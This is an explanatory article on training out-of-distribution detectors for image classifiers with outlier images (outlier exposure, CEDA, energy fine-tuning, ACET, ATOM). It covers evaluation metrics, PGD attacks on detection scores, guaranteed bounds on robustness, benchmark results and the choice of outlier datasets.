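# Outlier exposure, ACET and ATOM: training out-of-distribution detectors on outliers, and how they fare under attack

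## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar inputs, and to attack a detector?

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture belongs to none of them. An out-of-distribution detector works alongside the classifier and flags such pictures. Outlier exposure, ACET and ATOM, published between 2018 and 2021, obtain a detector by training on extra images from outside the classes, so that the classifier learns to be unsure about them. ACET and ATOM also perturb those extra images during training, much as an attacker would, so that a small malicious change should not make an unfamiliar picture pass as a familiar one.

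An in-distribution input is an image of the kind the classifier learned to classify. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a test image that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Outliers are auxiliary images used in training as examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### Why a classifier is confident about unfamiliar inputs

Most classifiers rest on what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption: test data come from the same distribution as the training data. The assumption is built into the arithmetic. For an input x and K classes, the network computes K numbers, the logits f₁(x) to f_K(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

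p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)))

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. The probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, whatever the picture shows, so confidence is never below 1/K, and it equals 1/K only when all the logits are equal. The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. For example, logits of 5, 1 and 0 give a confidence of about 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

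A less confident output function would not fix the problem, because training gives the network no reason to learn what separates its classes from everything else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that is shown an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence, though it looks like neither. They also point out that many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, show several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label to choose even though the pictures are familiar. A detector that treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity therefore confuses doubt about which label applies with doubt about whether any label does.

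The practical worry is that a model can fail without anyone noticing. Hendrycks and Gimpel mention a medical diagnosis model that keeps returning confident answers on cases it should pass to a doctor. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, note that a system with a working detector can call in a human operator or fall back to a safe state. If an attacker can disable the detector with an invisible change to the picture, the system loses that protection.

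### Scores, thresholds and two ways to grade a detector

A detector assigns each input x a number, the detection score s(x). The most common score is confidence, but some detectors base the score on the probability of an extra "outlier" class. A high score means the input looks familiar, so the detector accepts x if s(x) reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise. The detector errs when it flags an in-distribution input (a false alarm) or accepts an OOD one. Raising the threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases false alarms.

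Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that no score trades off the two errors better than the density of x among in-distribution inputs divided by its density among OOD inputs. (They use the inverse ratio, which scores unfamiliarity.) But nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will turn up, so the denominator is unknown, and the ideal detector changes with it. This suggests why the choice of training outliers could matter so much.

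The usual measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts against the share of OOD inputs that it accepts, but the area has a simpler reading. Draw an in-distribution input x and an OOD input z at random; then

AUC = P( s(x) > s(z) )

On unperturbed inputs this is called the clean AUC. A detector that guesses at random scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%. Suppose three in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The in-distribution input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the clean AUC is 8/9, or 89%.

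The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so confidence can be a poor probability and still a useful score. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 72% on pictures of outdoor and indoor scenes, which is far too high for images that belong to none of its classes. The AUC was still 95%, because the genuine CIFAR-10 images mostly scored higher.

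A deployed detector, however, has to run at a single threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, notes. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. In the small example, the detector must accept all three in-distribution inputs to reach 95%, so the threshold is 0.6, and one OOD input in three gets through. Real figures are often worse. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for confidence and closely related scores, with no attacker involved.

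False positive rates need care when compared between papers, because papers differ in which class they count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts OOD inputs as positive, so its false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. The AUC is the same under either convention.

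### Near, far and the standard image sets

How hard detection is depends heavily on which inputs the detector has to reject. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines near OOD inputs as those close to the boundary of the training data, where they are easily confused with it, and far OOD inputs as those well away from it. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, draws the line more concretely. Its near OOD sets differ from the training data only in what they depict, while its far OOD sets also differ visibly in style. For a classifier of small photographs of objects, a bottle is near and a handwritten digit is far. Which inputs still count as familiar is less settled. The tutorial would count a dog of a breed missing from the training set as OOD, while Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because the label "dog" still fits.

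Most of the evidence on outlier exposure, ACET and ATOM comes from a handful of image sets:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of pictures in 100 classes. It serves as a near OOD test for CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the other way round.
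- SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs, a far OOD test for both CIFAR sets.
- LSUN contains photographs of scenes. Meinke and colleagues use its classroom pictures, shrunk to CIFAR size.
- Restricted ImageNet is the part of ImageNet that shows nine types of animals, at a much higher resolution. Its OOD tests include aircraft, cars and flowers, the last of which are awkward because some of the animal pictures show insects sitting on flowers.

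For the full ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. They could not sort by meaning because a thousand classes leave little that is clearly remote. "Near" therefore partly means "hard" by definition, but the gap between near and far sets is still informative. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that plain confidence gets a clean AUC of 72% on SSB-hard, a near set drawn from other ImageNet categories, and 88% on iNaturalist, a far set of nature photographs.

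### How an attacker searches for a familiar-looking version

An attacker who could change a picture at will could simply replace it with a photograph of a cat. To make the question meaningful, researchers limit the change. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the perturbation radius ε is the most by which any single value may move. The allowed versions of an image z form what mathematicians call an l-infinity ball around it:

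B(z, ε) = all valid images u with |uᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Papers in this area often use a radius of 0.01 or 8/255 (about 0.031). Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, so the smaller radius lets an attacker shift each pixel value by up to about two and a half levels, and the larger by up to eight. Either shift is hard to notice, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image (counting the three colours) at once, each in whichever direction helps the attack.

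The standard way to find a harmful combination is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. Their version raises the classifier's error. To make an OOD input look familiar, the attacker runs the same procedure on the detection score:

1. Start at the image z, or at a random point in the ball around it.
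2. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the score.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the favourable direction.
4. Return any value that has left the ball, or the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat, often for dozens or hundreds of steps, then start again elsewhere and keep the best result.

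Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where Π stands for the return to the ball and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry:

z(t+1) = Π( z(t) + α · sgn ∇s(z(t)) )

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.500, the radius ε is 0.01 and the step size is 0.004. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, PGD moves the value to 0.504, then 0.508, then 0.512, which the projection cuts back to 0.510. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can adjust its direction when the score is nonlinear.

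Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the true worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final error values were close together, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They concede that one can never be certain an attack has found the most harmful input, and their experiments were on ordinary classifiers. Detectors trained to be unsure around outliers are harder to test with PGD because, as Meinke and colleagues observe, this training flattens the score, so the gradient may be exactly zero. PGD then stays where it started, even if the ball contains a version of the input that the detector would score as familiar.

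### What the attacker is after

An attack on the classifier tries to change the label, while an attack on the detector tries to change the detection score. Confusing the two makes a detector look safer than it is. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a detector for existing networks and measures how many inputs an attacker can get both misclassified and past the detector, with the detector set to raise false alarms on 5% of normal inputs. Attacks that targeted only the classifier succeeded on 16% to 77% of inputs, depending on the network. Attacks that also targeted the detector succeeded on 86% to 99% at the best balance of the two aims. With too much weight on the detector, success fell to between 15% and 24%, presumably because the attack then neglected the label.

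An OOD input has no correct label, so an attacker only has to raise its score until the detector accepts it, which lets through something a human should have looked at. The reverse attack lowers the score of an in-distribution input until the detector flags it. This causes a false alarm, or many if the attacker wants to make the system useless.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran both attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with confidence as the score, and averaged the results over several OOD sets. At a radius of 8/255, the AUC fell to 28% when the attack lowered the scores of in-distribution inputs, and to 4% when it raised the scores of OOD inputs. Confidence, the baseline score for nearly ten years, therefore offers almost no resistance to an attacker who targets it.

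Much of the work on ACET and ATOM considers only attacks on OOD inputs. Meinke and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an imperceptible change should never make a detector treat an unrelated picture as familiar, but that a familiar picture with a strange perturbation might fairly count as unfamiliar. They add that making a classifier robust on in-distribution inputs lowers its accuracy. The first argument is reasonable as a definition of unfamiliarity, but it does not help an operator who has to deal with the false alarms. A two-sided attack alters both in-distribution and OOD inputs.

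### Worst-case, adversarial and guaranteed AUC

The quantity one would like to know is the worst-case AUC: the AUC when each OOD input is replaced by its most familiar-looking version within the allowed ball. In symbols,

worst-case AUC = P( s(x) > max s(u) ), with the maximum over all u in B(z, ε)

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for networks of realistic size, so researchers trap it between two numbers they can compute. An actual attack finds some version of z with a score a(z). The true maximum is at least that high. The AUC computed from these scores is the adversarial AUC, or AAUC. A mathematical proof can supply a ceiling c(z) that no allowed version exceeds, for instance through interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. The AUC computed from the ceilings is the guaranteed AUC, or GAUC. For every OOD input, then,

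a(z) ≤ max s(u) ≤ c(z)

An in-distribution input that beats the ceiling also beats the true maximum, and one that beats the true maximum also beats whatever the attack found. Each condition is easier to meet than the one before, so the averages over all pairs follow in the same order:

GAUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ AAUC

In the small example, suppose an attack raises the three OOD scores to 0.95, 0.85 and 0.25, and a proof gives upper bounds of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65 on them. The in-distribution scores stay at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

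| OOD scores | Pairs in the right order | Measure | OOD inputs accepted at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed: 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 8 of 9 | clean AUC, 89% | 1 of 3 |
| After the attack: 0.95, 0.85, 0.25 | 4 of 9 | AAUC, 44% | 2 of 3 |
| Proven ceilings: 0.97, 0.92, 0.65 | 2 of 9 | GAUC, 22% | up to 3 of 3 |

After the attack, the input at 0.9 still scores higher than two OOD inputs, and those at 0.8 and 0.6 score higher than one each, which gives an AUC of 4/9. When the ceilings replace the attacked scores, 0.9 and 0.8 exceed only the 0.65, and 0.6 exceeds none, which gives 2/9. The worst-case AUC is therefore at least 2/9 and at most 4/9. A stronger attack might lower the upper bound and a tighter proof might raise the lower one, but the lower bound cannot exceed the upper.

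A high AAUC may mean that the detector is robust or that the attack was weak, and we can't tell which from the number alone. A high GAUC proves that the detector is robust for the given radius and test set, but a low one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the proof may be loose. Meinke and colleagues enter a GAUC of 0 for detectors without a usable ceiling, which means that there is no proof, not that the detector was measured to fail.

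An AAUC below 50% means that a randomly chosen attacked OOD input usually looks more familiar to the detector than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, so the detector does worse than a coin toss. At the 4% that Stoica and colleagues measured, this happens in about 96 pairs out of 100. Reversing the score could repair such a detector on a fixed set of data, but not against an attacker. Unperturbed OOD inputs still score low, so they would now pass, and the attacker can also reverse the direction of the attack.

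An AUC above 50% can make a detector look more robust than it is. The threshold for FPR95 must accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so it depends on the lowest-scoring ones. Suppose 90% of in-distribution inputs score 0.9, the remaining 10% score 0.3, and every attacked OOD input scores 0.5. The AUC is 90%, but to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs the threshold has to drop to 0.3, which lets in every OOD input and makes FPR95 100%. Meinke and colleagues found a similar gap when they attacked a version of ATOM that they had trained on CIFAR-100, with SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs and a radius of 0.01. The AAUC was 67%, which looks like partial robustness. But the FPR95 under attack was 97.4%, so a detector set to accept 95% of in-distribution images would have accepted almost every attacked house number.

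## How does training on outliers separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a classifier to label in-distribution images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over the classes for outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added the second task through the training loss alone. The classifier keeps its architecture and list of classes, and its confidence still serves as the detection score.

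### The objective

For a classifier with K classes, OE minimises

loss = average over in-distribution images (x, y) of [ −ln p(y | x) ] + λ · average over outliers z of [ −(1/K) · Σₖ ln p(k | z) ]

The first average is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the classifier puts more probability on the correct label. The second is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. It reaches its minimum, ln K, when the classifier gives every class probability 1/K. The weight λ balances the two. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, which hardly changed classification accuracy.

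Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The outlier loss is

−(ln 0.91 + 9 · ln 0.01) / 10 ≈ 4.15

against a minimum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Nearly all of it comes from the nine tiny probabilities. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is p(k | z) − 1/10, which is 0.81 for "cat" and −0.09 for every other class. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes the cat logit down and the other nine up. The push weakens as the probabilities approach 1/10 and vanishes when they get there.

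Training changes the network's weights, which all images share, so lowering confidence on one outlier also alters the logits of other images, including those of genuine cats. To keep both parts of the loss low, the network has to learn features that distinguish in-distribution images from outliers.

### What an ideal classifier would predict

Some images could plausibly come from either source, and for these the two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions. Take such an image x. Let d_in(x) and d_out(x) be its density among in-distribution images and among outliers, and let tₖ be the true probability that an in-distribution image like x belongs to class k. The contribution of x to the expected loss is then

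−Σₖ aₖ · ln p(k | x), where aₖ = d_in(x) · tₖ + λ · d_out(x) / K

Moving a sliver of probability from class j to class k changes this at the rate aⱼ / p(j | x) − aₖ / p(k | x). At the minimum no such move helps, so the ratio is the same for every class, and the ideal probabilities are proportional to the aₖ. The aₖ add up to d_in(x) + λ · d_out(x), and dividing by that sum gives

p(k | x) = w(x) · tₖ + (1 − w(x)) / K, where w(x) = d_in(x) / (d_in(x) + λ · d_out(x))

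Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved an equivalent result. The ideal prediction is a mixture of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution. The weight on the class probabilities, w(x), is the probability that x is familiar when each outlier is counted λ times. For example, with ten classes and λ = 0.5, an image whose class would be unmistakable if it were familiar has a w of 2/3 and an ideal confidence of 70% if such images are equally common in the familiar data and the outliers. If they are twenty times as common among the outliers, w is 1/11 and the ideal confidence is 18%.

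The weight w rises with d_in/d_out, the density ratio that Paplhám and colleagues identify as the best possible detection score. This ratio is the best score only for OOD inputs that follow the same distribution as the training outliers, but OE is meant to catch inputs that don't. For an image that occurs in neither source, both densities are zero and the formula gives no value for w. The classifier's output then depends on how its learned features extend to new images, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues describe OE as teaching heuristics.

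The heuristics learned from one kind of outlier can work on surprisingly different kinds. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of house numbers with photographs from the web as outliers, then tested it on icons and emojis. When set to catch 95% of the icons, the original classifier wrongly flagged 11.4% of house numbers, while the fine-tuned one wrongly flagged 0.3%. Presumably the network had learned what house numbers look like in enough detail to reject most other things.

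But the features learned from outliers can also fail to carry over to other unfamiliar inputs. For a classifier of 365 types of scene, with mostly photographs of objects as outliers, OE barely improved detection of 69 other types of scene, raising the clean AUC from 61.5% to 63.1%. Features that separate scenes from objects are little use for separating one kind of scene from another, so the choice of outliers matters a good deal. The loss also covers only the outliers themselves and not slightly altered copies of them, which an attacker could exploit.

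### Other losses for the same purpose

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) developed a similar method at the same time in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They proved that when a network uses the common ReLU activation, which makes its logits piecewise linear in the input, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the network's confidence towards 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues still concluded that correcting the softmax output after training would not be enough and that training had to change.

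Their method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), uses smoothed noise as its outliers. Half of these images start as random pixels and half as training images with the pixels shuffled. On each outlier z, CEDA penalises the logarithm of the confidence:

CEDA loss on z = ln maxₖ p(k | z)

Like OE's loss, CEDA's loss is smallest when the probabilities are uniform, but its gradients are different. For the outlier with probability 0.91 on "cat", the gradient is 0.09 on the cat logit and −0.01 on each of the others, a ninth the size of OE's. As the classifier becomes more confident, CEDA's gradient shrinks, while OE's approaches its maximum.

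The ideal predictions under CEDA and OE also differ. If x clearly belongs to one class, minimising CEDA's loss gives full confidence where d_in(x) exceeds λ · d_out(x) and confidence of 1/K where it is lower, whereas OE gives a gradual mixture of the two. This difference hardly matters when the outliers are noise, because noise almost never resembles a real photograph, but it would matter if they were natural images.

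A more obvious approach is to label every outlier as an extra class, K+1. The ideal probability of this class is 1 − w(x), so subtracting it from one gives w(x). A binary discriminator trained only to tell in-distribution images from outliers also estimates w(x). It can be a separate network or an additional output of the classifier.

Energy-based fine-tuning looks quite different. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, score an image by its energy,

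E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

where low energy means familiar. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the class probabilities and the confidence unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so energy captures something that softmax discards. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number both have a confidence of about 100%, but their energies are −11.19 and −7.11. To widen such gaps, they fine-tune the classifier with a penalty on in-distribution images whose energy is above one margin, m_in, and on outliers whose energy is below a higher one, m_out:

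penalty = average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average of max(0, m_out − E(z))²

Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the ideal energy falls linearly from m_out to m_in as the probability that the image is familiar rises from 0 to 1. Ranking images by this energy therefore gives the same order as an ideal discriminator.

### Different losses, the same quantities

These results led Bitterwolf and colleagues to their main finding: many of the methods estimate a combination of just two quantities. One is w(x), the probability that the image is familiar. The other is m(x), the largest of the true class probabilities tₖ, which shows how clear the class would be if the image were familiar. The discriminator, the energy score and the extra class (when its own probability supplies the score) use w alone. OE's confidence combines the two:

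OE score = 1/K + w(x) · (m(x) − 1/K)

To see whether the choice of loss matters in practice, they trained most of the methods with the same network, schedule and data augmentation. They did this for five combinations of in-distribution images and outliers, covering both CIFAR sets and Restricted ImageNet.

| Training | Detection score | Ideal value of the score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
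| No outliers | confidence | no ideal value for OOD inputs | 60.8% |
| OE | confidence | 1/K + w · (m − 1/K) | 19.5% |
| Extra class | one minus its probability | w | 19.3% |
| Extra class | largest probability of a known class | w · m | 19.6% |
| Classifier and discriminator in one network | discriminator output | w | 18.9% |
| Classifier and discriminator in one network | discriminator output times confidence | w · m | 18.4% |

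Training on outliers cuts the FPR95 by about two thirds, and the choice of loss then changes it by just over one percentage point. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that classifiers with a reject class did worse than OE. That difference disappears in these results, so it may have come from details of training.

The averages obscure a difference between near and far OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set and web photographs from OpenImages as outliers, a separate discriminator got a clean AUC of 96.4% against house numbers but only 58.6% against CIFAR-100, not much better than guessing. The confidence of an ordinary classifier trained without outliers got 89.6% against CIFAR-100, and OE got 90.0%. So OE's good score on this near set came almost entirely from the uncertainty about classes that the classifier already had. Training on outliers helped mainly with images that looked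 less like CIFAR-10.

That built-in doubt can also mislead. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin and is trained with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same for every country. An ideal classifier shown that side gives each of the K countries a probability of 1/K, which is also what OE teaches it to do for a poker chip. The OE score therefore cannot separate the two, though a discriminator would do so easily. The product w · m also works, because it is 1/K for the coin and close to 0 for the chip. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this product as the safest choice for an unfamiliar situation.

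Sharing a network with a discriminator can make a classifier's confidence a better detection score, even when nothing in the loss requires the classifier to be unsure about outliers. On CIFAR-10, training the two together cut the average FPR95 of this score from 53% to 29%, which suggests that part of the gain from outliers comes from better features. On CIFAR-100, however, the figure stayed at 67%.

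The evidence for energy-based fine-tuning is mixed. Liu and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, against 8.5% for OE. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead found 18.6% for energy fine-tuning and 15.2% for OE, though they fine-tuned the energy model for only ten epochs (passes through the training data) and trained the OE model for a hundred. More recently, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both for ten epochs in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and OE again did better, with 13.8% against 18.2% for energy fine-tuning. The early advantage of energy fine-tuning therefore looks specific to its original set-up.

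The methods differ little in accuracy, so the choice between them may depend on convenience. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, notes that adding a class to an already fine-tuned model disrupts its learned features. The study therefore started again from a general-purpose model to test the extra class. OE keeps the same output classes and can be applied to an existing classifier.

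### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tested OE on five image classifiers and three text classifiers. Most of the image classifiers were Wide Residual Networks, a standard convolutional design, which they first trained normally and then fine-tuned with OE for ten epochs. The outlier images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small web pictures, or from ImageNet categories outside the usual thousand. The researchers chose λ using artificial validation images, such as scrambled or colour-inverted training pictures, so that they didn't tune it on the OOD test sets.

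Averaged over eight or nine OOD sets and ten runs, the clean AUC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. The gains were larger for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of 64-by-64-pixel images (64.9% to 92.2%), and for the scene classifier (66.5% to 90.6%). The house-number classifier's AUC was already 98.0% and rose to almost 100%.

These averages include artificial noise, which makes OE look more effective. For CIFAR-100, OE raised the clean AUC from 64.7% to 95.7% against Gaussian noise, but only from 75.4% to 75.7% against CIFAR-10, the one near out-of-distribution set in the test.

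For text, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia and the classifiers were small recurrent networks. Training on outliers raised the clean AUC from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier of newsgroup topics, from 82.1% to 99.3% for one of question types, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It also helped models that have no classes. PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is, was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs but assigned higher probability to images of house numbers, which gave it a clean AUC of 15.8%. Fine-tuning with a loss that favoured the photographs over outliers raised this to 75.8%.

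Training with outliers from the start worked better than fine-tuning with them, though it took more computing time. On CIFAR-10, the share of genuine images flagged when catching 95% of OOD inputs fell from 9.5% to 6.2%, and the classification error fell from 5.3% to 4.3%. Scoring inputs by the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution instead of confidence also helped, especially with many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut the false-alarm rate from 14.0% to 7.5%. This makes sense because OE shapes all the probabilities, while confidence depends only on the largest.

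### Where outlier exposure stands in 2026

OE remains a common baseline, and researchers are still trying to improve its loss. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the confidences of familiar and OOD inputs still overlap noticeably after OE. They add a penalty when the gap in confidence between in-distribution images and outliers is smaller than a set margin. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue instead that the uniform target is too strong and destroys useful information. A school bus is more like a truck than a cat, but the target forces the classifier to rate both labels equally likely.

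Adaptive-confidence OE replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the classifier's prediction. It divides the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before applying softmax, which brings the probabilities closer together but preserves their order. For the outlier with probability 0.91 on "cat", a temperature of 4.5 gives a target of about 0.23 for "cat" and 0.085 for each other class. The push on the cat logit drops from 0.81 to about 0.68. The method learns T during training, with a second loss term that draws the softened prediction towards the uniform distribution.

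For images that are plainly outliers, the method has the same end point as OE and mainly slows the approach to it, because when T is above 1, only the uniform prediction equals its own softened copy. The theoretical case is also incomplete. It rests on an upper bound for the gap between familiar and OOD scores, and lowering that bound does not prove that the gap itself is smaller.

Wan and colleagues compared the methods under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet that Zhang and colleagues introduced so that large-scale tests would take less compute. T2FNorm is one of several recent training methods that use no outliers. All figures are FPR95.

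| In-distribution set and OOD type | Confidence, no outliers | T2FNorm, no outliers | OE | Adaptive-confidence OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 48.2% | 26.5% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 31.7% | 12.8% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 54.8% | 58.5% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 58.7% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200, near | 54.8% | 55.7% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200, far | 35.4% | 25.3% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

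The adaptive version beats OE in every row, though by less than one point on near inputs for CIFAR-100. Learning the temperature seems to add little. With T fixed at 4.5, the FPR95 on far inputs was 11.4% for CIFAR-10 and 46.3% for CIFAR-100, about as good as with a learned temperature.

Plain OE is clearly useful on near inputs for the two CIFAR sets but not on far ones, where T2FNorm does better in all three cases. On far inputs for ImageNet-200, OE has a lower clean AUC than confidence without outliers, 88.2% against 90.1%. In the older experiments, OE helped most with far inputs. The outliers are a likely reason for the difference. For the CIFAR classifiers, they were other categories from the family of images that supplies Tiny ImageNet, one of the near test sets, so this shared source may partly explain the strong near results.

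On the full ImageNet, Shen and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 61.9% for OE. This was better than the 75.2% for confidence alone but worse than the 49.5% for Mahalanobis++, a detector that works on an existing classifier without retraining it. On CIFAR-10, OE did better than Mahalanobis++, with 13.8% compared to 19.6%.

The ImageNet comparison is slightly uneven because the classifier behind Mahalanobis++ was less accurate (68.7% against 75.9%), and differences between classifiers can affect how detectors rank. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors of this kind on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture. They found that the ranking depended on how each classifier had been trained and that no detector was best in every case.

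Outliers may hold more useful information than OE extracts. Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, fits one low-dimensional space to the network's internal features for in-distribution images and another to those for outliers, then checks which of the two reconstructs a test image better. With the same outliers that OE used, it reached an FPR95 of 36.3% on ImageNet and 4.4% on CIFAR-10. However, it did not beat OE on every measure. With 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had the lower FPR95 (63.6% against 69.2%), but OE had the higher clean AUC (85.8% against 80.8%).

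## Which outliers should a detector be trained on?

Nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs a detector will receive, so researchers train it on large, general image collections and hope that some of the images resemble those inputs. For small images, they at first relied almost entirely on 80 Million Tiny Images. After it was withdrawn, they had to use other collections, and the results before and after the change show how much the choice of outliers matters.

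### The main outlier sets

80 Million Tiny Images is a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures, gathered automatically from the web using nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) notes that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from this collection. When a CIFAR classifier trains with Tiny Images as outliers, the outliers therefore have the same size and origin as the CIFAR pictures.

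Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found offensive nouns among the categories, including racist and misogynistic slurs. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew the dataset that summer and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), the creators blamed the fact that the images had been gathered automatically. They added that even manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, because the images were too numerous and too small.

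OE doesn't use the labels of its outliers, so the offensive categories had no direct effect on training. Meinke and colleagues still moved to OpenImages, a public collection of photographs, but kept their Tiny Images results in an appendix so that others could compare them with older work. Bitterwolf and colleagues also moved to OpenImages, using 8,945,291 pictures of many different sizes, all shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

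Tiny Images are too low in resolution for classifiers of larger pictures, so the outliers for these usually come from ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues used the version with about 22,000 categories. For Restricted ImageNet, whose classes are nine types of animal, Meinke and colleagues used the rest of the standard ImageNet training set. An advantage of this choice is that human labels already separate the outliers from the familiar classes.

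### Outliers that show familiar classes

A general web collection has no such separation. It contains cats and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so OE trains the classifier to give high confidence to some pictures of cats and low confidence to others. Hendrycks and colleagues removed from Tiny Images every picture that also appears in a CIFAR set, which keeps the test images out of training but leaves other pictures of cats in. Removing whole categories would work only as well as the labels are accurate, and *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that the accuracy of many Tiny Images labels is unclear. Bitterwolf and colleagues do not mention filtering OpenImages by class.

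The formula for OE's ideal prediction gives an idea of the harm. Suppose that a share c of the outliers shows one particular in-distribution class, that these pictures look exactly like the genuine ones, and that all K classes are equally common. For a clear picture of that class, the density among outliers is c · K times the density among in-distribution images. The weight on the true class probabilities is then

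w = 1 / (1 + λ · c · K)

If λ = 0.5 and 1% of the outliers show a single in-distribution class, the ideal confidence on an in-distribution picture of that class is still about 96% with ten classes. It falls to 67% with 100 classes and 17% with a thousand, because each class makes up a smaller part of the in-distribution data, so the outliers that show it are a larger share of its pictures. If the same 1% were spread evenly over all the classes, the ideal confidence would stay above 99% for any number of classes.

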